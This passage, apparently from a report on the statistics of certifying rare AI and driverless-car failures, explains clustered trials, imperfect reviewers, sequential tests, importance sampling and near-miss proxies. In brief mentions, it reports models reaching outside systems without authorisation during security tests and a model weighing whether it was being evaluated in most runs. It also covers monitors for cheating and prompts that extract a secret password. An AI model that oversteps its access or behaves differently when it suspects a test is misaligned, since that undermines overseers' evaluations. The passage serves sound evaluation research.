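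Still, a regulator who approves a system on a short clean record is relying on prior belief, whether or not anyone writes it down. The same formula can be used to calculate how strong that belief must be. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 0.001 and the regulator's prior belief is that the true rate is 0.0001 or lower. To reach 95% confidence after 1,000 clean trials, the regulator must start with 89% confidence in that belief. After 250 clean trials, the number of patients in Utah's first phase, the required starting confidence is 94%. The regulator would have to be almost convinced before the first patient, and critics could ask what evidence supported that 94%.

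## When do the trials prove less than their number suggests?

Real test records usually violate at least one assumption behind the 3/n upper bound, such as that trials are independent or that reviewers recognise every failure. The record then provides only as much evidence as a smaller number of trials that meet the assumptions, and one can often roughly estimate that number.

### Trials that come in families

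Suppose an evaluator writes 12 harmful requests and rephrases each one until there are 300 prompts, in 12 families of 25. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the other 24, so those 24 add little evidence. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of trials in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 when results within a family are no more alike than results from different families and 1 when they are always identical. The effective number of trials is the actual number divided by the design effect. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 300 prompts count as about 88. If all 300 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.3% instead of 1%.

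Kaur treats this as a first approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average. The more careful method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. For 300 clean trials in 12 families, the two methods can differ a good deal:

| Correlation within families | Effective trials | Upper bound from effective trials | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
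|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% | 22% |

The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every family has the same result. They have to estimate it from an earlier version of the system that sometimes failed, or assume a fairly high value. Writing more families is better. At ρ = 0.1, 12 families never count as more than 120 trials, however many rephrasings each one contains, while 300 unrelated requests count as 300.

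Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests that ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. This works for average scores on large tests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the correction fails on small tests, where a Bayesian model of the clusters does better. If every trial agrees, the calculated standard error is zero, so the correction is useless.

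The right grouping isn't always obvious. Utah's renewals can be grouped by patient or by drug. If the prescription assistant had something wrong about apixaban, it would probably make the same mistake with every patient who takes it.

### What counts as one trial

Anthropic's test of Claude 2 can be counted as 328 prompts or as 1,640 responses, five to each prompt. Four prompts drew at least one bad response, and Kaur gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Each of those four could have drawn between one and five bad responses, so between 4 and 20 responses were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Dividing four by 1,640 gives the lowest figure, which is right only if each of the four prompts drew a single bad response. There is no evidence of that, and Anthropic mentions one prompt for which about half the responses went wrong.

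The rate per response matters for an ordinary user who asks once, but an attacker who can repeat a request until it works faces something closer to the rate per prompt. Sampling five responses per prompt does help to find unreliable refusals, since a prompt that fails half the time would show no failures 50% of the time with one response but only 3% of the time with five. However, the 1,640 responses this produces from 328 prompts are not equivalent to testing 1,640 independent prompts.

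The unit is even larger when a human expert attacks the system. In Kaur's view, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the attempts depend on each other. A second trial would need a different expert who shares no notes with the first.

One such campaign can still be strong evidence. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to reduce the odds as much, if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. But the 90% has to come from running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a test.

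### Failures that nobody notices

If reviewers notice only a share s of failures, then failures appear in the record at the rate sp instead of p. A clean record therefore puts the upper bound on sp at 3/n, and the bound on p is about

3/(sn)

If reviewers catch 70% of failures, as the radiologists did with cancers in the clinic, s is 0.7, and ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 427 clean trials instead of 299. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with the planted commands, it takes about 2,200.

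Vets use the same correction to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, which covers a viral disease of cattle, assumes a blood test that detects 80% of infections. To rule out infection in 3.5% or more of herds at 95% confidence, inspectors need 106 herds to test negative, compared with 85 for a perfect test. The 80% is uncertain. Experiments put the detection rate at 83%, a preliminary field study in Bulgaria at 59%, and later field trials at 75–80%. If the Bulgarian figure were right, 106 negative herds would rule out only infection rates of 4.7% or more.

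False alarms create another difficulty, because even a perfect system then has flags in its record. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with this by converting the tolerated failure rate into a tolerated rate of flags:

tolerated flag rate = f + (s − f)p0

where f is the share of safe outputs that the judge flags. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses an equivalent expression for animal and human disease surveys. Take a judge that catches 80% of failures and flags 2% of safe outputs, with a tolerated failure rate of 1%. The judge would flag 2.78% of outputs from a system right at the limit, and 2% from a perfect one. These rates are so close that a perfect system would need about 1,200 judged trials for an even chance of passing at 95% confidence.

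That calculation assumes that the evaluator knows f exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate it from a small set of human-labelled outputs and make the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty. With only 100 safe outputs labelled, the allowance in this example would be about 2.3 percentage points. That is more than the 0.78-point gap between the perfect system and the limit, so adding judged trials would not help. It is usually cheaper to have a person recheck every flag, which removes most false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to correct for.

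An average value of s can hide failures that the search could never have found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Even a perfect estimate of the search's accuracy on the transcripts it included wouldn't have accounted for the ones it left out. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

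The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its automated monitor for cheating on examples people had found by hand, but still reports the monitor's counts as lower bounds. That is sensible, since examples found by hand are probably the easier ones to spot.

### Trials unlike the cases in use

If one kind of case makes up 0.1% of the trials but 20% of the cases in use, a system that always fails on it has a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. It would then fail on at least one case in five in use. If the trials left out that kind of case, the system could pass a test of any length. A clean record on one mix of cases therefore puts no limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless the evaluator can justify what Kaur calls a *linking assumption* about how the two are related.

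One usable assumption is a limit on how under-represented any kind of case can be. If no kind is more than r times as common in use as in the trials, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the trials, and the bound becomes 3r/n. With r = 5, 299 clean trials rule out only a failure rate of 5%, and ruling out 1% takes about 1,500. If 2% of cases in use have no counterpart in the trials, the evaluator has to add 2 percentage points to the bound, since the system might fail on all of them. (Evaluators who skew a test on purpose can reweight the results, provided they know both mixes.)

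In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski show more generally that the number of tests needed to certify a system in several environments at once depends on how widely the environments are spread. They measure this spread with a statistic called the χ²-radius.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. A hospital whose mix of cases fell mainly in the weak categories would see far more errors than it would expect from the overall figure. The 2,268 comparisons also come from only 81 notes, so they provide less evidence than 2,268 independent comparisons would.

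Kaur measured the gap for two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, by comparing them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with each other, more than three times their score of about 0.057 with the real queries. A second method, based on a neural network's representation of meaning, gave almost the same result.

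This is good evidence that the test sets don't represent ordinary traffic, but it is harder to say how much that matters. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and harmful prompts ought to look different from those. The comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble what real attackers write, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Textual similarity also can't supply a value for r, because two prompts can look alike and have very different failure rates.

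These corrections multiply. If the 300 clean prompts in families of 25 count as 88 independent ones, and the reviewer catches 70% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If some kinds of case are also three times as common in use as in the test, it rises to about 15%.

### Changes after the test

A test record describes the version of the system that the evaluator tested. If the developer later retrains the model or edits its instructions, the old record applies to the new version only under a further assumption about how similarly the two behave. For a system that makes simple decisions, the evaluator can easily measure this similarity by running both versions on the same cases and counting how often their decisions differ. If they differ on a share c of cases, the new failure rate is at most the old one plus c.

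No physician has to judge these comparisons, so there can be many of them. If the old and new versions of a prescription assistant made the same decision in all of 30,000 cases, c would be at most 0.01% at 95% confidence. A physician could review only the cases where the decisions differed. The method is less useful for systems that write free text, because the wording can change from one run to the next even when the model stays the same.

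A developer who finds two failures in 299 trials, fixes them and reruns the same trials will probably get a clean record. But the developer has fitted the system to those trials, so this record is much weaker evidence than a clean record on 299 new trials would be.

Earlier versions of a model matter too if people were already using them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers usually see only the final version, shortly before release, although the company's staff may have used earlier versions for months. A clean record for the final version does not rule out failures during those months.

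A system can also change its behaviour because it recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

### Repeated attempts

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test on one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The risk is the same when a company tests ten candidate models, all with a 1% failure rate, and releases one that passes. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the chance of at least one error in k independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, where α is the chance of error in each. This approaches 1 as k grows.

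Extending a test after a bad result has a smaller effect, because the earlier failures stay in the count. Extending once, to 473 trials, raises the chance of passing the system from 5% to only 7.6%. An evaluator who would also continue to 628 trials after a second failure, and to 773 after a third, passes the same system about 11% of the time, even though each of these plans is valid by itself. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test with no limit on its length will eventually get the desired result by chance.

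Stopping early because the system has already failed does no harm. Under the 299-trial plan, the first failure settles the outcome, so the evaluator can skip the remaining trials. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves, for vaccine monitoring, that a test stopped this way is exactly as powerful as the full one. If a system fails 1% of the time, the shortened test takes about 95 trials on average instead of 299.

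### Sequential tests

A *sequential test* sets the stopping rule in advance, which lets the evaluator stop early for good results as well. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The evaluator chooses an unsafe failure rate, say 1%, and a good one, say 0.1%, and updates the likelihood ratio Λ after every trial. Each clean trial multiplies Λ by 0.99/0.999, which lowers it by about 0.9%, and each failure multiplies it by ten. An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of each error approves when Λ falls to 1/19 and rejects when it reaches 19.

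In this example, the system passes after 326 trials with no failures, 581 with one or 837 with two. It fails if two failures occur in the first 185 trials. The shortest fixed test that meets the same limits on both errors takes 628 trials and allows two failures. For a system with a failure rate of 0.1%, the sequential test would take a little over 400 trials on average, about a third fewer than the fixed test. A test that rejects after a single failure can pass a system after just 299 clean trials, fewer than the sequential test's minimum of 326, but it doesn't give good systems a fair chance of passing.

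Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving for tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models, with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) puts the theoretical saving between 36% and 75%, with the largest savings when the evaluator demands very small error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at the two failure rates the test is designed to distinguish. But individual runs can be long, particularly if the true failure rate lies between those two, so evaluators should also set a maximum number of trials.

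Some comparisons exaggerate how much sequential testing saves. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) says that telling whether an AI agent succeeds 95% or only 85% of the time takes about 58 sessions with a sequential test and 184 with a fixed sample. The 184 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that keeps error rates within their limits but requires more sessions than necessary. An ordinary fixed test for the same two rates, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, would need about 90 sessions, so the sequential test again saves about a third.

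### Tests that allow stopping at any time

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also warns that a sequential test fails if a team ignores the planned boundaries and stops when the dashboard looks good. *Anytime-valid* tests let a team stop whenever it likes. They work like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least 1%. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the claim is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches $20 and reject the claim at 95% confidence.

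Reaching $20 takes 332 trials if there are no failures. The ordinary 299-trial plan is a riskier version of the same bet, in which the money grows by a factor of 1/0.99 after each trial without a failure, and a single failure loses all of it.

The bets also show the problem with making ten attempts. A developer who loses everything and starts again with a new dollar has put in two dollars and has to count both. To make ten attempts fairly, the developer would split the first dollar into ten stakes of 10 cents. Each stake would then need 528 clean trials to grow 200-fold and reach $20.

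Zhou and colleagues apply this method to audits in which people hunt for failures, choosing each case based on earlier results. Their auditor bets that the system performs below a set standard on some group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor can declare a failure at any point. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group could declare a failure after 15 to 25 cases.

Approval is slower because, as Zhou and colleagues prove, no valid test can give real support for a pass before the auditor has used up a budget of cases fixed in advance. Until then, the auditor might be about to find the weak group. A pass also depends on how good the auditor is. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weak group. The small numbers of cases were enough because the failures were concentrated and frequent. Twenty cases can expose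 a group where the system is often wrong, but 20 cases without a failure still leave a 95% upper bound of 14% on the failure rate.

### Certifying several situations at once

A company may want approval for 20 situations together, for example 20 groups of drugs. If each had a failure rate of exactly 1% and its own 299-trial test, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of a false certification by the number of situations, which lowers it from 5% to 0.25% per test. Each test then requires 597 clean trials instead of 299, and the total for all 20 rises from 5,980 to 11,940.

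This protection also makes good systems fail more often. With a true failure rate of 0.1% in every situation, a company could expect about 15 of the 20 to pass the shorter test but only 11 to pass the longer one. A later refinement by Holm gives the same protection with fewer trials. Only one situation needs the full 597 clean trials, and the requirement falls in steps to 299 for the last, for a total of about 10,200. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to every comparison that was run, so that a user can't shrink the correction by reporting only the best results.

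The regulator doesn't need a correction if it will approve the 20 situations only as a package, and only if all of them pass. In that case, 299 trials each are enough, because a package with an unsafe situation can be approved only if that situation passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The disadvantage is that good systems would almost never be approved. With a failure rate of 0.1% in each situation, the chance that all 20 have clean records is about 0.25%.

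A correction is also unnecessary if each situation does separate harm and the regulator weighs the consequences of each decision. The rule u ≤ 1/(1 + L) gives the same answer for blood thinners whether or not the regulator is also considering 19 other groups of drugs. The Bonferroni correction is appropriate when the regulator will approve every situation that passes and wants to be 95% sure that none of them is unsafe.

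## Can rare failures be measured with fewer trials?

An evaluator using the rule of three needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000. Most of those trials would be routine cases with almost no chance of failing. The evaluator can avoid many of them by testing mainly where failures are likely, by extrapolating from the worst results of a small test, or by counting milder events that happen more often. Each method relies on an assumption about where failures come from.

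### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means testing the cases that are likely to fail more often than they occur in use, then giving each result a weight that corrects for this. If cases of type x make up a share P(x) of use and a share Q(x) of the test, the weight is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate after n trials is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if trial i failed and 0 if it didn't. A type that is ten times as common in the test as in use counts a tenth as much. On average the estimate equals the true failure rate, provided that every type of case that can fail has some chance of appearing in the test.

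Suppose one type of renewal makes up 0.1% of use, and the prescription assistant gets 10% of these wrong but makes no other errors. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%. An ordinary test of 1,000 renewals would include about one of the dangerous type and would have a 90% chance of showing no failures.

Suppose the evaluator uses half of the 1,000 trials to test the dangerous type and draws the other half from everything else in its usual proportions. About 50 of the 500 dangerous cases fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. The standard error is about 13% of that figure, and an ordinary test would need roughly 560,000 trials to be as precise.

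This precision applies only to the dangerous type. The other 500 trials had no failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate for everything else is 0.6%, sixty times the estimate. A single failure there would have a weight of almost 2 and add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. If all 1,000 trials had been ordinary ones with no failures, the upper bound would have been 0.3%. Targeted testing is therefore much better at measuring a danger the evaluator knows about, but worse at ruling out others.

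The evaluator also has to know how common each type is in use. If the evaluator assumes that the dangerous type makes up 0.1% of renewals but it actually makes up 0.5%, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and running more trials won't reveal the error. Records of earlier use are one source for these shares. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next response. This gives a realistic mix of cases, as long as people use the new model in much the same way as the old one.

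### A dangerous type that the test misses

Suppose there is a second dangerous type, also 0.1% of use, on which the assistant fails half the time. The true failure rate is then 0.06%. If the evaluator's test cases don't include this type, the estimate stays at 0.01%, and more trials only make it look more certain.

Including the second type at its natural frequency is better, but not by much in a short test. In 78% of such tests, the 500 ordinary trials would include no failure of this type, and the estimate would again be about 0.01%. Otherwise it would be at least 0.2%. The estimates would average out to the right answer over many tests, but the evaluator runs only one and will probably get about one-sixth of the true rate.

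Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that the usual statistical checks can fail to reveal such an underestimate, because they use the spread of the results and a missed type of failure contributes nothing to it. They propose drawing a boundary around the region where failures occur, deliberately wider than necessary, and estimating how often cases fall inside it, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Their proof that no failure lies outside the boundary assumes, roughly, that making circumstances worse never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for a car following another car too closely, but much less so for a language model, which may fail on one wording of a request and handle a harsher one correctly.

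### Measuring "five-nines" reliability

Engineers call a system that works 99.999% of the time "five-nines" reliable, which allows one failure in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried to make failure rates near this level practical to measure in language models. They took nine templates for primary-school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. A computer can work out the right answer to every version, so the reference answers take almost no effort to produce.

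Kim and colleagues found that failures clustered on a few values. One model often went wrong when a recipe called for one cup of water, because it needlessly converted the cup into teaspoons. Another made mistakes when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. To find such values automatically, they used the *cross-entropy method*, which starts by sampling all versions equally and, after each round, raises the sampling rate of values that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, the evaluator mixes in some ordinary sampling so that every version can still be selected, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

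The savings varied a lot, even between templates where a single value accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Value behind most failures | Share of failures | Reduction in trials on that template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water | 86% | 5 to 7 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 82% | 4 to 5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | an area of 35 | 81% | 83 to 156 times |

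The ranges come from mixing in different amounts of ordinary sampling. Across all templates, the savings ranged from none to 156-fold, and most were more than twofold.

The largest reduction in trials also depended on how Kim and colleagues defined a trial. They asked each question several times and took the majority answer, which removes occasional errors but leaves consistent ones. With 16 answers per question, the method cut the number of trials for Gemini on that template by a factor of up to 156, but with four answers it cut almost none. An ordinary user who asks once may also get the occasional errors, which are harder to target.

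Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured were 0.01% or higher, at least ten times the five-nines limit. Where a model never failed, they used an ordinary exact upper bound of 0.00053%. That bound is probably too low because it counts a million resampled votes as a million trials, although the votes came from 16 to 40 stored answers to each of about 100,000 problems.

The method works less well on very reliable systems because it uses the failures found in one round to decide what to sample in the next. If a round finds none, the next round samples in the same way. For a system that fails once in 100,000 problems, a first round of 10,000 would find no failures 90% of the time. An evaluator could test the prescription assistant in much the same way by varying the drug, the dose, the patient's age and their other medicines, but a physician would have to judge each result.

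### An upper bound from targeted tests

A certifier needs an upper bound as well as an estimate, and weighted results call for a different formula. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that every trial counts as 0 or 1, while a weighted failure can count as 0.002 or 2. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that allows for this:

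upper bound = p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results, β is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, and W is the largest possible weight. To keep W small, the evaluator draws only a share α of the trials from the suspected danger zone and the rest from ordinary conditions, so W is at most 1/(1 − α).

One of the paper's writers works at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* presents the method as a way to assess robots, drones and autonomous vessels in three steps: find the region where failures are likely, target it, and certify the resulting failure probability. The first step uses a statistical model to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, updating the estimate after each simulated run and choosing the next run near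 that boundary.

In the first case study, a car has to brake behind another car. A simplified calculation, which assumed hard braking, had marked certain combinations of speed and distance as safe. With gentler braking, 0.845% of these combinations ended in a collision, nearly all of them close to the edge of the region marked safe. Running ten times as many simulations cut the targeted method's error to about a tenth of its earlier value, while ordinary testing's error fell only to about a third.

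The gain was much smaller for a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million simulated flights, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38% with targeted testing and 1.43% with ordinary testing, and the true rate was about 1.37%. The learned danger zone had missed some of the failures. Both case studies involve failure rates near 1%, which ordinary simulation can measure quite well, so they are weak evidence about failures a thousand times rarer.

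The formula gives a loose bound when no trial fails and only its last term remains. At 95% confidence, with half of the trials targeted, that term is about 17/n, nearly six times the rule of three. In the renewal example, the bound after 1,000 trials would be 1.7%, although the estimate is 0.01%. Bounding the two types of renewal separately gives about 0.6%. The method is therefore most useful when the evaluator can easily run a great many trials and expects some of them to fail. DNV adds that the bound holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right.

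### Rare answers to the same prompt

A language model can answer a prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

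Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computing. Angell and colleagues instead altered the model's internal signals to make it less safe and sampled from the altered version. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a failure rate of about one in 10,000.

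Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model to make the rare event likelier and measured probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to check, this cut the computing needed to measure events rarer than one in ten million by a factor of more than 800 on average, including the computing used for retraining. The estimates were still rough, with 95% of those made from 128 samples typically falling within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

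A factor of 16 matters little if the estimate is one in a billion and the tolerated rate is one in a million. But the events tested there were simple, such as whether particular pieces of text appeared, and the largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters. An altered model may also learn to produce an event almost entirely by the easiest route, which would usually make the estimate too low. Calculating the weights also requires the exact probability of each answer, which outside testers of commercial models often can't get.

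### Forecasting from the worst cases

Extrapolation can work even when the test produced no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a one-in-a-million probability will almost certainly look safe if the evaluator tries it once, but it is still more dangerous than a prompt at one in a billion. They use the ten most dangerous prompts in the test to estimate how much more dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

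Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. In a simplified example with two invented points, one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many prompts has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst prompt in the test.

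Tests of the method used Claude models and prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off, though in many of these cases both the forecast and the true value were very small probabilities.

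The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A certifier who used them as upper bounds would have about 66% confidence, well short of the usual 95%, and so would need to add a margin. The largest deployment in the study was only 1,000 times the size of the test, and the prompts in both came from the same source.

According to Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), such forecasts tend to overestimate risk for most ordinary distributions, which is the safer error. But they underestimate it when deployment contains a rare kind of failure that the test happened to miss, because the line then describes only the milder cases.

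Two experiments created this situation on purpose. In one, a program had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. The test would contain 0.15 such grids on average and the deployment about three, so the test would include none 86% of the time, while the deployment would include at least one 95% of the time. In the other, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a few prompts were designed to extract it. For one password, the forecast chance that the worst prompt would succeed was about 35%, but the true chance was about 93%.

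Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. At first, the training often achieved this by making the model worse on many tasks, so they blocked changes that raised any task's risk. The final version cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grids. Both experiments were small, and the training tasks included the rare kind of failure. The method may help with dangers that developers already know how to produce, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with dangers nobody has thought of.

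### Near misses

Road engineers have long counted near misses because crashes are too rare to judge a single junction by. The robotaxi company Waymo similarly reports crashes at several levels of severity. The calculation behind such stand-ins is

rate of severe events = rate of milder events × share of milder events that turn severe

Suppose a fleet has 200 close calls in 100,000 trips, and one close call in 50 ends in a crash. That makes four crashes per 100,000 trips. But the one-in-50 ratio must itself be measured. If it came from three crashes in 150 close calls, its 95% upper bound is about 5%, which would mean ten crashes per 100,000 trips. Counting more close calls doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because a more precise ratio requires observing more crashes.

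The ratio also has to be the same where the evaluator measured it and where the system will operate. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after allowing for the type of road and other features. Dividing the average rates in their data gives a rough number of hard-braking events per crash:

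| Type of road | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 4,000 | 2,900 |
| Arterial | 4,300 | 3,700 |
| Highway with junctions | 3,200 | 310 |
| Controlled-access highway | 590 | 1,400 |

The published rates are heavily rounded, so small differences mean little. But applying the figure for California's local roads to its controlled-access highways would predict only about a seventh of the actual crashes. The statistical link was also more than ten times as strong in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) as in California (0.02). Hard braking can therefore help a road authority decide which roads to examine first, but it can't supply a crash rate for a new place. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) likewise calls near-miss measures in general reliable for ranking severity but unreliable for absolute risk.

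Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Researchers disagree about whether the causes are similar. According to *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), some consider conflicts and crashes separate kinds of event, while others think that a conflict becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action. Rear-end collisions fit the second view well. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) points out that the same braking by the car in front can end in a near miss or a crash, depending on how quickly and how hard the driver behind brakes.

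That example also shows why a ratio measured on human drivers may not apply to a driverless car. If software replaces the driver behind, it changes the reaction that separates a near miss from a crash. A car that brakes early will have fewer crashes per near miss than a human driver. One that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake at all, so it can have no hard braking on record before the collision.

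Utah's disagreements over missing information probably have different causes from dangerous drug interactions, so a drop in these disagreements would be weak evidence that serious harm had become rarer. Dangerous renewals that a pharmacist stops before the patient gets the drug would be a better proxy, since the pharmacist's check is the only thing between them and an injury. But the ratio of stopped renewals to injuries would stay the same only if pharmacists kept checking as carefully.

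An evaluator who can run many tests can measure the ratios instead of assuming them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts that make a model produce extremely long replies. The method keeps the prompts with the longest replies, makes small random changes to them, and keeps only the new versions whose replies are still long enough. Then it raises the required length and repeats. If one prompt in ten gives a reply of over 1,000 words, one in ten of those gives over 2,000, and one in ten of those gives over 4,000, the chance of a reply over 4,000 words is one in 1,000.

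Eshra and colleagues applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Because the prompts were artificial strings of text, the researchers offer the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method also needs a scale on which severity rises gradually. Reply length works because a reply has to pass 2,000 words before it reaches 4,000, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner may have no milder version for the search to start from.

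## How much driving does it take to show that a driverless car is safe?

A driverless car's failures are easier to identify than a prescription assistant's, because recognizing a crash doesn't take a second opinion. Human drivers' crash rate is also an obvious choice for the tolerated failure rate, so a regulator can check whether the car crashes less often than they do. But people have few serious crashes per mile, so a car has to drive a very long way to show that it has fewer.

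### RAND's estimates

By 2016, Google's test fleet of 55 driverless cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from that year, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough to show that such cars are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles). By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

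Such a test would reject most cars that were only somewhat safer than human drivers. A car with a death rate 20% below the human rate has about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, while a car with a rate 90% below has a 74% chance.

Kalra and Paddock therefore asked two harder questions. The first was how far the cars must drive for an evaluator to estimate their death rate to within 20% either way. This takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The second was how far they must drive to show an improvement on human drivers:

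n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ))²

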